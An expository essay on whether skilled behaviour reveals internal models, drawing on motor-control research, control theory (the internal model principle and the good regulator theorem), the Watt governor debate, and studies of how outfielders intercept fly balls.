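# Inferring internal models from skilled behaviour, in motor control and in AI

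## Why the same skilled behaviour can come from different mechanisms

An internal model is something inside a person, animal or machine that stands for how its body or surroundings behave. The idea is central to the study of motor control, which asks how nervous systems produce movement. Researchers in artificial intelligence use a closely related idea, the world model, to discuss what a trained system has learned about its environment. In both fields, observers often infer a model from skilled behaviour. They see a waiter keep a full tray level, or a program make legal moves in a board game, and conclude that a model of trays or boards lies behind the performance. That inference can be wrong, because a learned rule that makes no predictions may produce the same performance, and so may the mechanics of a body. The term "internal model" also has explicit, implicit and as-if senses, and some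 old disputes, such as the one over how a fielder runs to a fly ball, depend partly on which sense each side means.

### The vocabulary of control

Engineers call the thing being controlled the plant. It could be the car someone is driving, or the arm and cup of someone drinking coffee. The controller turns sensory input and goals into commands to the plant. A thermostat, for example, compares the room's temperature with the setting and switches the boiler on when the room is too cold. A policy is the full mapping from what an agent has observed, and its goal if it has one, to its actions. A commuter's policy therefore covers what she would do at every junction in any situation, including those she never encounters.

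In feedback control, the controller measures the result so far and corrects it, as a person does when turning a shower tap until the water feels right. In feedforward control, the controller sends the command in advance. *Mechanical control* (Reynaga and Azizi, 2026) defines a strict form in which the command runs from start to finish without any adjustment from the senses. *Clarifying Proprioceptive Training* gives an everyday example of feedforward control: muscles in the ankle, leg and trunk tighten milliseconds before a person's arms lift a heavy object.

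*Internal models in the cerebellum* (Wolpert, Miall and Kawato, 1998) describes two kinds of internal model, using "model" in the explicit sense of an actual representation in the nervous system. A forward model predicts the next state or sensation from the current state and the command sent. An inverse model gives the command needed to produce a desired result. A driver uses a forward model if she predicts how far the car will roll after a certain push on the brake, and an inverse model if she works out how hard to push to stop at a chosen line.

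A choice of action is model-based when it uses predictions of the action's consequences, as when a driver compares two routes home by predicting the traffic on each. It is model-free when it follows a learned or built-in rule without using such predictions, as when the same driver turns left at the church because turning left has generally worked. These labels describe how a system chooses its actions, not how far-sighted the actions look. The habitual left turn may avoid a traffic jam that the driver has never thought about. The distinction is also less clear in some cases, since an inverse model and a well-trained rule both turn a goal and a sensation directly into a command. One difference is that an inverse model represents the plant, so it should also work for movements that nobody has practised.

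### Why delay seemed to require prediction

Hot water takes a few seconds to travel from the tap to the shower head, so someone who keeps turning the tap until the water feels warm turns it too far, then makes the opposite mistake when turning it back. *Dysmetria and Errors in Predictions* explains that a hand under delayed feedback control overshoots in the same way. When the hand arrives at its target, the controller is still receiving signals that show it short of the target, so it keeps pushing the hand forward. The correction then overshoots in the other direction. Gentler corrections reduce the swinging but slow the movement.

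People intercepting moving targets rely on visual information that arrives late. In *Mechanisms of Visuomotor Interception*, Márquez and Treviño (2026) estimate that processing visual motion takes about 50 to 75 milliseconds, the first visually guided corrections of the arm take 90 to 130, and the full loop from eye to movement takes 150 to 250. In *Intercepting moving targets*, Brenner, Bom and Smeets (2026) had 22 people strike a disc that travelled across a screen at 60 centimetres a second and jumped a centimetre sideways once the hand had set off. The hand began to respond 114 milliseconds after the jump, whether people slid a finger through the disc or tapped on it. This figure measures only the start of a correction, so it is consistent with a longer delay for the whole loop. Contrast, the muscles involved and the visibility of the hand also affect the delay. At this speed, the disc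 moves almost 7 centimetres in the 114 milliseconds before the hand begins to react, and 12 centimetres in 200 milliseconds.

A forward model can compensate for the delay in sensory feedback. In the scheme that Wolpert and colleagues describe, the controller sends its command to the muscles and a copy to the forward model. The forward model estimates the arm's current state, and the controller uses that estimate instead of delayed feedback. Because the real feedback still arrives late, a second model represents the delay and holds each prediction back by the same interval. The system can then compare each sensation with the matching prediction and use the mismatch to correct the movement and keep the models accurate. Engineers call this arrangement a Smith predictor.

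Wolpert and colleagues argue that pure feedback control cannot produce fast, coordinated arm movements, because biological feedback loops are slow and make only small corrections for a given error. *Preventing late corrections reveals anticipatory motor control* goes further, concluding that the nervous system must continuously estimate a target's future states to intercept it. The second claim does not follow from the first. Because of the delay, a successful command must suit a later moment than the one the eyes have registered, but a controller could get the timing right without representing that later moment.

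### Three accounts of one skill

Suppose that someone carrying a full cup of coffee takes a light knock on the elbow, and nothing spills.

In a model-based explanation, the carrier's nervous system holds a forward model of arm, cup and liquid, predicts how the coffee will slosh after the knock, and picks a hand movement that keeps the predicted slosh below the rim. Straub and Rothkopf (2024), in *If it looks like online control, it is probably model-based control*, write the general form in two steps. At each moment t, the agent combines its previous belief with the new observation yₜ to get a new belief, bₜ = g(bₜ₋₁, yₜ), where a belief summarises how probable the various states of the world are. It then uses that belief to select an action, uₜ = π(bₜ), with π chosen to keep the expected cost low. The internal model is part of g, which has to represent in some way how the world changes from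 one moment to the next.

On the model-free account, the carrier has learned from years of spilling coffee to map the felt and seen motion of the cup to movements of the hand. The simplest version omits the belief, so uₜ = π(yₜ). Straub and Rothkopf call this online control, meaning that current sensory information guides the movement throughout. For example, a person can intercept a target by steering so that it stays in a constant compass direction while they close in on it, without ever working out where they will meet it. Training can also produce such rules. Márquez and Treviño point to legged robots whose neural networks learned in simulation, by reward alone, to cross rough ground and recover from falls. The designers specified no forward or inverse model, but many of these networks receive a history of observations and actions, so training may have built something like a model inside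 them.

In the mechanical account, the skilled behaviour comes from the arm itself. Muscles and tendons have stiffness and damping, and the right amount of each lets a limb absorb a knock before any nerve signal has made the round trip. Reynaga and Azizi use "mechanical control" for changes in movement that come from materials, structure and geometry without a change in neural commands. The immediate responses of muscle, called preflexes, act within a few milliseconds, an order of magnitude faster than neural reflexes, according to *Muscle preflex response to perturbations in locomotion*. They need no neural input at the time, though *Effects of sensorimotor delays and muscle force capacity limits* adds that they depend on how active the muscles already are and on the position of the joints. The nervous system can therefore prepare a limb's response in advance, without having to intervene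 during the disturbance.

In *Body Mechanics, Optimality, and Sensory Feedback*, Sharif Razavian, Sadeghi and colleagues (2023) studied a version of the coffee cup task. People used a robotic handle to move a simulated cup with a ball rolling inside it, and the handle sometimes gave a brief backward shove. The researchers then built control models of the task. When a model included the arm's stiffness and damping, it handled the shoves about as well by replaying its commands without sensory feedback as it did with feedback. An observer who attributed the recovery to a quick sensory correction could therefore be inferring a process that never took place. Miłkowski (2018) argues more generally in *Morphological Computation* that a well-shaped body sometimes makes a computation unnecessary, and that it is then wrong to describe the body as doing the computation in place of the brain.

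Different parts of the same skill can rely on different mechanisms. A person carrying a cup across a room might plan the walk with an internal model, correct the cup's tilt by a simple rule, and rely on the elbow joint to absorb sudden knocks. This makes it harder to infer internal models from behaviour, because evidence for a mechanism in one part of a skill doesn't show that the other parts use it.

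### A target seen 0.2 seconds late

A small example shows how complete the overlap can be. A dot moves along a line at a steady speed v, and a hand has to land on it. The controller receives each position x of the dot after a delay of 0.2 seconds. If we assume for simplicity that the hand arrives the instant the command goes out, it has to land at x + 0.2v.

Suppose x is the dot's last seen position and v is its velocity. One controller, the predictor, stores the facts that its information is 0.2 seconds old and that dots keep their speed. It uses them to calculate the dot's present position, x + 0.2v, and sends the hand there. The other controller, the lead rule, sends the hand to x + kv, where k is an adjustable number that starts at zero. The rule raises k a little whenever the hand lands behind the dot and lowers it whenever the hand lands in front. After enough practice, k settles at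 0.2 and the misses stop. Nothing in the lead rule represents a delay or how dots move.

With a dot moving at 60 centimetres a second, both controllers aim 12 centimetres ahead. At 30 centimetres a second both aim 6 ahead. An observer might hope to settle the matter by watching a thousand more trials, but the arithmetic of evidence rules this out. By Bayes' rule, the odds on the predictor against the lead rule after seeing some data are the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio

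P(data | predictor) / P(data | lead rule).

The two controllers assign the same probability to any given landing point, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 on each trial, and the product over a thousand trials is also 1. Random scatter in the hand doesn't change this ratio as long as the scatter is the same for both controllers.

A property of a system is identifiable when the available data and the stated assumptions fix it uniquely. In the example, the size of the lead is identifiable. Dividing the distance ahead by the speed gives 0.2, and more trials will make that estimate more precise, but no number of these trials will identify the mechanism that produces the lead.

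The controllers can behave differently when conditions change. If the delay grows to 0.3 seconds, a predictor that can register the new delay aims 18 centimetres ahead of the faster dot at once, while the lead rule still aims 12 centimetres ahead and lands 6 centimetres short until practice raises k. If the dot instead accelerates at a rate a, the delay of 0.2 seconds puts it at x + 0.2v + 0.02a. For an object in free fall, the extra term is about 20 centimetres. A predictor that stores the law of falling includes this term on the first attempt, and the lead rule misses. But interpreting these results depends as much on assumptions about the predictor as on the data, because a predictor that cannot register the longer delay also lands 6 centimetres short, and one that knows only about steady motion also misses the falling object by about 20 centimetres. Early success under changed conditions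 is therefore better evidence for a model than failure is against one, provided the system has had no chance to practise under those conditions.

Straub and Rothkopf found the same overlap in a more realistic task. They simulated a walker intercepting a target, once with a model-based controller and once with the constant-direction rule, and then fitted each controller to the other's average path. The fits were close across a wide range of settings, so average paths could not distinguish the two. When they added realistic noise and delay, the model-based walker stayed fairly reliable, but the rule-following one began to miss. Success rates and trial-to-trial scatter are therefore more useful than average paths for telling the controllers apart. However, they had built the delay into the model-based controller but included no term for it in the rule. A rule with a learned lead, like the one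 above, would have been a stronger alternative to test against the model-based controller.

Successful control also does not show that a model is accurate. *Cartpole Swingup with Observational Dropout* considers the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. One can choose random, incorrect equations for the cart and pole, design a controller that would balance the system they describe, and use it on the real one. The pole stays up for a wide variety of wrong equations, even though they give useless predictions and the wrong length for the pole.

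### Kinds of test

To tell the accounts apart, experimenters need evidence other than more of the same successful performance. They have five main ways to get it.

- Remove feedback, for example by hiding the target in mid-action, because an internal model should be able to guide behaviour for a while without current input and a rule that runs on current input cannot.
- Change a physical constant, such as gravity or the length of the delay, and record whether behaviour fits the new value at once, comes to fit it through errors, or goes on fitting the old one.
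- Perturb the plant with a push or an added load and time the response, since one that begins within a few milliseconds is too early for the nervous system to have produced it.
- Change the goal and leave the surroundings alone, because a model of the surroundings stays useful for the new goal while a rule trained on the old goal may not.
- Intervene inside the system, by altering the part that supposedly holds the model, and check whether behaviour shifts in the way the altered prediction implies.

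All of these need the rival accounts to be stated precisely beforehand, and the model-based account often isn't. Zhao and Warren (2017), in *Intercepting a moving target*, faced this problem when they planned to blur or hide a target while people walked to intercept it. They found so little in the literature about how accurate or lasting an internal model should be that they wrote out several versions. If the model is highly accurate, performance should stay good however faint the target becomes. If it is cruder, errors should grow and then level off. If the senses constantly update it, errors should grow with the blur and then shrink once the target disappears completely, because no bad information is coming in. They also allowed that a person might do tolerably well after the target disappeared by remembering where it had been, which requires no model of how it moves.

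## Explicit, implicit and as-if internal models

The internal models that Zhao and Warren set out differ in accuracy and in how long they last without fresh input. All of them presuppose that something inside a walker might do the modelling, but many claims about internal models are weaker than that.

A system has an explicit model if a distinct component makes predictions that the rest of the system consults, and that component can also serve other tasks. A ship's navigator with a tide table has an explicit model. A system has an implicit model if someone who inspects the controller's structure or parameters can recover information about the plant or its surroundings, even if no component predicts anything. The lead rule for the moving dot is an example, because its learned value matches the delay. A system has an as-if model if an observer can describe its behaviour as though it were using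 a model. This claim is about how well the description fits, and it can be true of an object with nothing inside it.

### A boat in a steady current

A small boat has to stay on a straight line while a current pushes it sideways. Let x be its distance from the line in metres, d the speed of the current, which is constant but unknown to the autopilot, and u the sideways speed that the autopilot orders from the engine. Then

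dx/dt = u + d.

The simplest autopilot orders u = −kx, so it pushes back harder the further the boat has strayed. It never gets the boat back to the line, because at x = 0 it would order no push at all and the current would carry the boat off again. With k = 0.2 and a current of half a metre a second, the boat comes to rest 2.5 metres out. An integral controller cures this by adding z, a running total of past errors:

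u = −kx − z, dz/dt = qx.

The total keeps changing while the boat is off the line, so the boat can rest only where x = 0. The order −z must cancel the current exactly there, so z = d. With q = 0.01 and z starting at zero, the boat drifts out to 1.8 metres after ten seconds and then comes back. After a minute it is 7 centimetres from the line and z is 0.49.

The autopilot's z is not an explicit model of the current, because no part of the autopilot uses z to work out where the boat will be. The autopilot only subtracts it from the order. In some ways, though, z behaves like an estimate of the current. If the position sensor fails and reads zero once the boat has settled, z stays at 0.5 and the boat keeps holding its place, so the autopilot passes the test of removing feedback. If the owner wants the boat on a different line, the right value of z is still 0.5, though z moves away from that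 value during the crossing and has to return. It would become part of an explicit model if an engineer added a component that read z and forecast how far the boat would drift with the engine off.

The implicit sense fits better, but z records the command that cancels the current rather than the speed of the current. Suppose weeds on the propeller cut the speed it delivers to 80 per cent of what the autopilot orders. The boat still returns to its line, but z now settles at 0.625, because that order produces half a metre a second. Converting z into the speed of the current therefore requires knowing the state of the propeller. Even with a clean propeller, an observer who recovers d from the orders learns something about the equation of motion but nothing about what is inside the controller. Any controller that holds the boat still has to order −d, since otherwise the boat would be moving. That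 includes the simple autopilot without z, which holds the boat 2.5 metres off its line.

The autopilot fairly clearly has an internal model in the as-if sense, because saying that it "thinks the current is half a metre a second" predicts its behaviour well. Engineers can rewrite some controllers of this type to contain an explicit estimator and still produce the same commands, which complicates studies of standing balance.

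### The internal model principle

Control theorists still call the integrator an internal model because of the internal model principle. Francis and Wonham's 1976 version applies to linear systems with fixed coefficients, in which the disturbances and the signals to follow contain no randomness. The controller has to keep the loop stable and bring the error to zero, even when certain parameters of the system change slightly. Any controller that does this must use feedback of the quantity it regulates, and its feedback path must contain a copy of the dynamics that generate those disturbances and signals.

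On the boat, the integrator is the copy. A constant current obeys dd/dt = 0, and the integrator obeys the same equation, dz/dt = 0, when the boat is on its line. It copies how the current changes over time and holds no information about hulls or propellers. If the current strengthens by 0.01 metres a second every second, the integral controller leaves the boat a metre off the line, and the engineer needs to add a second integrator to remove the error. For a tidal current that rises and falls in a regular wave, the controller needs an oscillator with the same period.

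The conclusion depends on requiring the autopilot to hold the line exactly even when conditions are imperfect. An autopilot with no integrator can get very close to the line if k is large, but Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, notes that feedback alone reduces the error only by reacting strongly to small errors. An autopilot with a current meter could order −kx − d and stay exactly on the line with no integrator, but only while the propeller is clean. With the weeds, it would settle about 60 centimetres off the line.

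Wonham also restates the principle for plain sets and functions, without requiring linearity. He assumes that the whole system always ends up moving in step with the outside world, that regulation is then perfect, that the controller's states reveal the state of the outside world over time, and that outside input drives the controller only when there is an error. Under these assumptions, the controller runs on its own while the error is zero, and it must run as a faithful copy of the outside world's dynamics. *The Internal Model Principle*, an explainer of this abstract version, points out that one can satisfy the condition about revealing the outside world by relabelling, merging any two outside states that never make a difference to the controller. The copy then covers only the distinctions to which the controller already responds.

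The assumption that the controller runs on its own is strong. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, describe a noisy system whose target allows some margin for error. Its controller must keep reacting to the noise to stay inside the margin, so it never runs on its own. They find it even harder to justify a further assumption in the standard theorem, that each state of the environment corresponds to exactly one state of the whole system. They also stress that the "model" in these theorems is a mapping between systems that an outside theorist draws, in contrast to an actual mechanism inside the controller. The principle therefore supports an implicit model, and only for controllers that meet its conditions.

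### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970) concluded in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* that a living brain, so far as it regulates successfully and efficiently, must learn by forming models of its environment.

In Conant and Ashby's setup, a system produces events s, a regulator produces events r, and the two jointly determine an outcome. When a hunter fires at a passing pheasant, for instance, the bird's flight and the hunter's aim together determine whether the shot hits. Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcomes, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each outcome. Entropy is zero when the same outcome always occurs and rises as outcomes become more varied. An optimal regulator minimises this entropy, whether or not the resulting outcomes are good. For example, a heating system that holds a house at exactly 5 degrees scores better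 than one that lets the temperature vary between 19 and 21.

For the proof, suppose a regulator's responses to the same event s sometimes lead to one outcome and sometimes to another. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome is more common overall would lower the entropy, so this regulator is not optimal. An optimal regulator can therefore vary its response to s only among responses that produce the same outcome. That variation is unnecessary, so the simplest optimal regulator gives one fixed response to each event, and its behaviour is a function h from system events to regulator events, r = h(s).

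In the theorem, "model" means only this function. For the boat, h could be a table that pairs each current with an equal and opposite order. If one response suited every event, h would be a constant, and a regulator that always did the same thing would count as a model of the system. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models, though they call these unnecessarily complex, so "every" in their title is too strong.

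Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, thinks the original paper may have the most misleading title and summary he has seen in mathematics. He mainly objects that the proof gives the regulator perfect knowledge of s from the start, so it never has to reconstruct anything. If the regulator instead receives an input from which s can be worked out, the theorem still shows only that it behaves as if it worked out s first. It may produce the same responses some other way. *Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem* calls the main theorem correct but trivial.

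Wentworth's repair adds a reason to store information. A regulator receives some data, keeps a summary M, and later receives a second input before it acts. For example, a scout studies a valley at dusk and writes a note for a commander, who will choose the mission in the morning. The scout doesn't know whether the commander will want to cross the river or hide from the road. Wentworth assumes that the final decisions are optimal, that M is as small as possible, and that the possible missions are varied enough that, whenever two sets of data support different beliefs about the valley, at least one mission has a different best plan under each. The scout must then write different notes when the data support different beliefs, or the commander would get some mission wrong. If two sets of data support the same beliefs, the notes must be identical, because any difference between them would be useless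 information. So M corresponds one to one with the probabilities that the data support for the state of the system.

This comes closer to an explicit model than anything in the 1970 paper, since M is a separate store that serves many tasks. But the theorem requires the system to be perfectly optimal and perfectly economical. Without the requirement of economy, a scout with plenty of paper could copy down everything in sight and leave the commander to work out each answer from the raw notes. No brain or trained network meets either requirement perfectly, and the theorem doesn't specify how far a system can fall short before the conclusion fails. A later theorem about AI agents also starts from competence at many goals, but it quantifies how far the agent falls short.

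### Who supplies the model?

The field of Artificial Life, which studies life-like behaviour in robots and simulations, has produced many agents that do their tasks with no apparent model. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) accept these cases, but they redefine what it means to have a model and prove that every good regulator has one in this new sense.

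Virgo and colleagues treat the agent and its environment as two coupled deterministic machines that move in discrete steps. An observer picks a good set, the joint states of agent and environment that count as success. The observer then finds a regulating set, a non-empty collection of joint states inside the good set that the system never leaves once it is there. For each internal state of the agent, the observer lists the environment states that can accompany it in the regulating set, and calls this list the agent's belief. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs always change consistently, as a person's would if that person knew how the environment works, ruled out possibilities with each new sensor reading, and sometimes forgot a detail.

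In a step-by-step version of the boat, what the autopilot "believes" depends partly on how an observer defines success and which regulating set they choose. If success means staying exactly on the line, the natural regulating set contains the states with x = 0 and z = d, and an autopilot with z at 0.5 "believes" that the current is exactly half a metre a second. If success means staying within 2 metres of the line and the observer chooses the largest regulating set, the same autopilot, reading zero error with z at 0.5, "believes" only that the current is between about 0 and 1 metre a second. The simple autopilot without z also gets beliefs about the current, provided the observer tolerates an error of a few metres, because its resting distance from the line depends on the current.

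The observer therefore supplies the model, by choosing what counts as the agent, what its goal is and how it achieves it. Virgo and colleagues add that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real properties of the system. Their theorem also applies to a doorstop, which has one state and regulates a door by staying in place. Its "belief" never changes, and they call this model trivial. At the other extreme, a detective's beliefs change with every clue. Conant and Ashby had told designers to start by building a model, but Virgo and colleagues do not draw that lesson from their theorem. It is an as-if result, and its interest lies mostly in how trivial the model is, which they cannot yet measure.

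### The dispute over the Watt governor

Philosophers have debated a similar question about James Watt's centrifugal governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine. The engine's flywheel turns a spindle with two hinged arms that carry metal balls. When the engine speeds up, the arms rise and a linkage partly closes the steam valve; when it slows, the arms drop and the valve opens. In 1995 Timothy van Gelder argued that the governor works without representations, and offered it as a better guide to the mind than the digital computer.

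Bechtel (1998), in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, takes the opposite view, that the angle of the arms represents the speed of the engine. Van Gelder pointed out that engineers explain the governor without mentioning representations. Bechtel answers that their explanations still depend on one, because the valve cannot use the speed of the flywheel directly, so Watt added arms that put the speed into a form the valve linkage could use. He accepts that mere correlation is not representation, but argues that the angle is a representation because the valve uses it. Van Gelder also denied that there is a proper correlation, since the arms lag behind the engine except at equilibrium. Bechtel treats the lag as ordinary misrepresentation, which any theory of representation has to allow.

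Van Gelder put most weight on a different argument. Arm angle and engine speed continuously determine each other, and he thought "standing for" was too simple a notion to describe that relationship. Bechtel sees no conflict, because one thing can stand in for another while also influencing it, as z and x do in the boat. Tonneau, in a review of later work, suggests that the two probably had different conceptions of representation, which would explain why neither persuaded the other. Bechtel's argument also doesn't show that the governor has an internal model. Even if the arm angle represents the engine's present speed, no part of the governor represents how the engine will respond to more steam.

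William Ramsey set a stricter standard in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007). Under his "job description challenge", anyone who calls an internal state a representation must explain what it does in the system that makes it one. States that take part in an internal simulation meet the challenge, because treating them as stand-ins explains how the system solves its problem. Many other states fail it, and according to Sprevak's review of the book, Ramsey proposes redescribing them as causal relays or dispositions, which would have little effect on the practice of cognitive science. By this standard the governor's arms are a relay, and z is hard to see as more than a relay with a memory. A forward model used to try out a command before it reaches the muscles would meet the challenge.

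Ward (2026) applies the challenge to states that direct behaviour, such as goals, and counts such a state as a representation only if it can bring about its outcome through different kinds of behaviour. A stored goal of reaching the line would qualify if it could use the engine, the rudder or a pair of oars. The integral controller has no such state, because its designer fixed the goal of zero error in the equations.

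### Evidence for each sense

Motor researchers use different criteria for what counts as an internal model. Wolpert, Miall and Kawato propose explicit models. Their Smith predictor has separate working parts, and they locate internal models in the cerebellum. Straub and Rothkopf's account requires less, since a controller could update beliefs in the way they describe without a separate component for the model. Zhao and Warren use a practical criterion, that a model should keep guiding the walker after the target disappears. Baltieri and colleagues ask whether cognitive scientists and control theorists mean the same mathematical object by "internal model", and offer only a partial answer.

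Success at a task is enough to justify describing a system as if it had an internal model, at least if the system fits Virgo and colleagues' definitions. Further successes add no support, but the description's usefulness can still count in its favour, for example if it predicts behaviour in new conditions better than an equally simple description without a model.

To show that a system has an implicit model, a researcher has to recover information about the plant or its surroundings from inside the system, and rule out trivial sources of that information, such as the commands that any successful controller would give. Comparing controllers that learned under different conditions helps. If the lead rule's number settles at 0.2 after training with one delay and at 0.3 after training with a longer one, the number carries information about the delay.

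An explicit model requires a component whose predictions the rest of the system uses. Intervening on a component to test for such a model can mislead. If z is forced from 0.5 to 0.7, the boat sets off against the current at 0.2 metres a second, just as it would if the autopilot used a model that overestimated the current. The case for an explicit model would be much stronger if the same change also affected a second task, forecasting how far the boat would drift with the engine off, but the integral controller makes no such forecast.

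## Running to catch a fly ball

A baseball outfielder usually starts running within about a second of the ball leaving the bat, and reaches the right spot as the ball comes down. The outfielder problem is the question of how people do this. One answer is that the player uses an internal model of ball flight, in the explicit sense, to predict where the ball will land, and runs there. The other is that the player follows a rule linking the ball's appearance to running speed, without ever working out where the ball will land.

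### Chapman's rule

In *Catching a Baseball* (1968), Chapman worked out what a player sees when a ball comes straight towards them. Suppose there is no air resistance, and measure the ball's height y from the player's eyes. If the ball leaves eye height at time 0 and returns to it at time T, gravity g gives it the height

y = ½gt(T − t).

The ball crosses the ground at a constant speed v, so its horizontal distance from a player standing at the landing point is v(T − t). The elevation angle α is how far up the player has to look, and its tangent is the ball's height divided by its horizontal distance:

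tan α = ½gt(T − t) / v(T − t) = gt / 2v.

The remaining time, T − t, cancels out, so tan α rises at a constant rate. For a ball that stays up for 3 seconds and travels 15 metres a second horizontally, tan α rises by 0.33 every second. A player who stands still 6 metres too deep sees tan α reach 0.27 after one second and 0.47 after two, then start to fall. For a player 6 metres too close, the values are 0.41 and 1.09, and half a second later tan α reaches 4.1 as the ball passes overhead.

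The same cancellation occurs for a player who runs at a steady speed and arrives on time. A player who starts e metres too deep and runs forward at speed e/T still has e(T − t)/T metres to go at time t. The horizontal distance to the ball is (v + e/T)(T − t), so tan α = gt / [2(v + e/T)], which also rises at a constant rate. In the example, the player 6 metres too deep runs at 2 metres a second and sees tan α rise by 0.29 every second.

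This result is useful to a player because it also works in reverse. Suppose the player keeps adjusting their speed so that tan α rises at a steady rate c. The horizontal distance to the ball is then always y/(ct). When the ball comes down to eye height, y is zero, so the distance is also zero and the player has reached the ball. The player can do this without knowing g, v or T. If the rise in tan α speeds up, they should move back, and if it slows down, they should move forward. Researchers call this strategy optical acceleration cancellation.

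The reverse argument doesn't depend on the shape of the ball's path, which matters because air resistance can shorten the flight of a well-hit baseball by up to 40 per cent. McLeod and Dienes (1996), in *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball*, point out that the rule still brings the player to the ball when there is air resistance, although the player may no longer be able to run at the constant speed Chapman had supposed.

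### Balls hit to one side

For sideways movement, Chapman suggested that the fielder keep the ball in a constant compass direction, which researchers call the bearing angle. A walker can use the same rule to intercept a moving target. Sailors watch for a constant bearing to recognise a collision course, and dragonflies appear to hunt by the rule.

Generalised optical acceleration cancellation combines Chapman's vertical rule with a rule for sideways movement. *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies* (Belousov, Neumann and colleagues, 2016) describes a version in which the player turns to track the ball and runs faster if it gets ahead of them in their field of view. In other versions, the player keeps the bearing angle constant or nearly constant.

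In 1995, McBeath, Shaffer and Kaiser proposed a single rule for both directions. Under their linear optical trajectory theory, the player runs so that the ball seems to climb in a straight line from the point where the batter hit it. This requires keeping tan α / tan β constant, where β is the horizontal angle the player sees between that point and the ball. The theory is meant to explain more than Chapman's, because many different running paths would cancel optical acceleration and his vertical rule doesn't determine which one the player takes.

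McLeod, Reed and Dienes (2001), in *Toward a Unified Fielder Theory*, tested whether players use departures from each rule to decide which way to run. They launched tennis balls from a height of nearly 15 metres towards six amateur players and analysed 165 catches. In 81 of a sample of 88 catches, changes in the rate at which tan α was rising correctly predicted whether the player would go forward or back. Curvature in the ball's apparent path predicted this correctly in 51, which is no better than chance. The players also started moving sideways an average of 220 milliseconds before they started moving forward or back. That delay alone bends the running path, so it is a simpler explanation for the slight curves that McBeath's group had treated as support for their theory.

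Wang, McBeath and Sugar (2014), in *Navigational strategy used to intercept fly balls under real-world conditions*, defended the linear theory with an experiment in a gymnasium. Eleven skilled catchers chased balls in front of a wall onto which projectors cast moving dots. When the dots moved sideways with the ball, the players ran forward first and then to the side, and when the dots moved against it they did the reverse. The theory predicts this if players judge the ball's path against the background, but a player who kept the ball at a constant bearing, also judged against the background, would probably make the same errors. Wang and colleagues also cite a study in which people chased toy helicopters. The linear rule described their running well, provided that it could restart after each sharp change in the helicopter's path, but allowing restarts makes the rule easier to fit and so harder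 to refute.

### Could the player predict the landing point?

McLeod and Dienes doubted that players have enough information to predict a landing point when they start to run. They calculated the paths of three balls launched at 45 degrees towards a player 45 metres away. One would land 5 metres in front of the player, one at their feet and one 5 metres behind. After 840 milliseconds the three paths still look almost the same, yet by then most competent players have set off in the right direction, which takes less information than knowing where to stop.

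McLeod and Dienes then filmed six skilled catchers facing a bowling machine. Optical acceleration stayed close to zero, and it differed reliably from zero in only three of 42 sampled successful catches. The players were still moving when they caught the ball, unless they had only a metre or two to cover. When the machine fired at 64 degrees instead of 45, the ball stayed in the air longer, and the player took more time to cover a similar distance. The researchers thought someone who knew the landing point would have run there and waited.

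That inference assumes that a player who can predict the landing point would want to arrive early. A player who also predicts when the ball will land can divide the distance by the time left and save effort by running only that fast. The slow runs therefore show that players don't hurry to a predicted landing point, but players may still be predicting it and pacing their run.

Players sometimes run ahead of the ball. In the 1954 World Series, Willie Mays turned his back on a ball hit deep into centre field, ran to the fence and caught it over his shoulder. In a press release about fly-ball research, Brown University (2010) suggests that Mays may have been lucky. But the physicist Peter Brancazio wrote in 1985 that the best outfielders can turn away, run to the landing point, and then turn round and wait. A player can't cancel optical acceleration without looking at the ball, so something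 else must guide that part of the run, perhaps a forecast of the landing point or just a remembered direction.

### Impossible trajectories

On an ordinary fly ball, prediction, acceleration cancellation and the linear rule all lead to a catch along much the same path. To tell them apart, Fink, Foo and Warren (2009), in *Catching fly balls in virtual reality*, changed the ball's vertical motion in mid-flight in ways that broke the laws of physics. Eight university baseball players and four softball players wore headsets and ran freely around a space about 12 metres square. The players moved forward or back as needed to cancel optical acceleration, and their movements contradicted both the linear rule and the prediction account.

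This is strong evidence that players don't calculate a landing point early in the flight and stick to it. It is weaker evidence that they don't recalculate continually, because changing the ball's motion would also change the recalculated landing point.

Real balls occasionally fly almost as strangely. *Paradoxical pop-ups* (2008) describes high balls with so much spin that the force from the spin exceeds air resistance. Their horizontal motion slows on the way up, as usual, but speeds up on the way down, and some of them trace loops. The paper argues that these flights mislead players who rely on optical rules, which would explain why even professionals shift about under them. Such errors are more informative than catches, since every account can explain a catch, but an internal model built from ordinary fly balls would go wrong here too.

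### Taking the target away

Zhao and Warren tested several versions of an internal model on ten people, who walked to intercept a green bar moving across a virtual scene at 0.6, 0.8 or 1 metre a second. After two and a half seconds, the bar stayed clear, became blurred to some degree or vanished, and the walkers had about four seconds left.

With the two faster bars, people fell further short as the blur increased, and the error jumped to about a metre when the bar vanished. While they could still see the bar at all, they turned more for faster bars. Once it vanished, their turning no longer depended on its speed, and they walked on in roughly the same direction. They still intercepted the slowest bar accurately when they couldn't see it, but they had finished turning before it vanished.

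A lasting internal model should have kept participants turning. Zhao and Warren acknowledge that the results could also fit a model that is constantly updated by vision and fades rapidly without fresh input, but they consider the constant bearing rule simpler. A forward model that makes up for sensory delay only has to predict about a fifth of a second ahead, whereas this experiment tested prediction over four seconds. The results are therefore strong evidence against a long-lasting model of the target's motion, but very weak evidence against a short-range one. Zhao and Warren also note that people can cope with very brief losses of sight when catching and reaching.

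In a 2015 review, the same researchers had concluded that an internal world model is neither necessary nor sufficient for action at normal levels of performance. They argued that a model is not sufficient because catching, reaching, driving and walking all deteriorate quickly without vision. This refutes the idea that a model can replace vision, but most model-based accounts treat vision as the model's main source of information. The claim that a model is not necessary rests on how well optical rules fit behaviour, and is only as strong as the evidence that a person using a model would behave differently.

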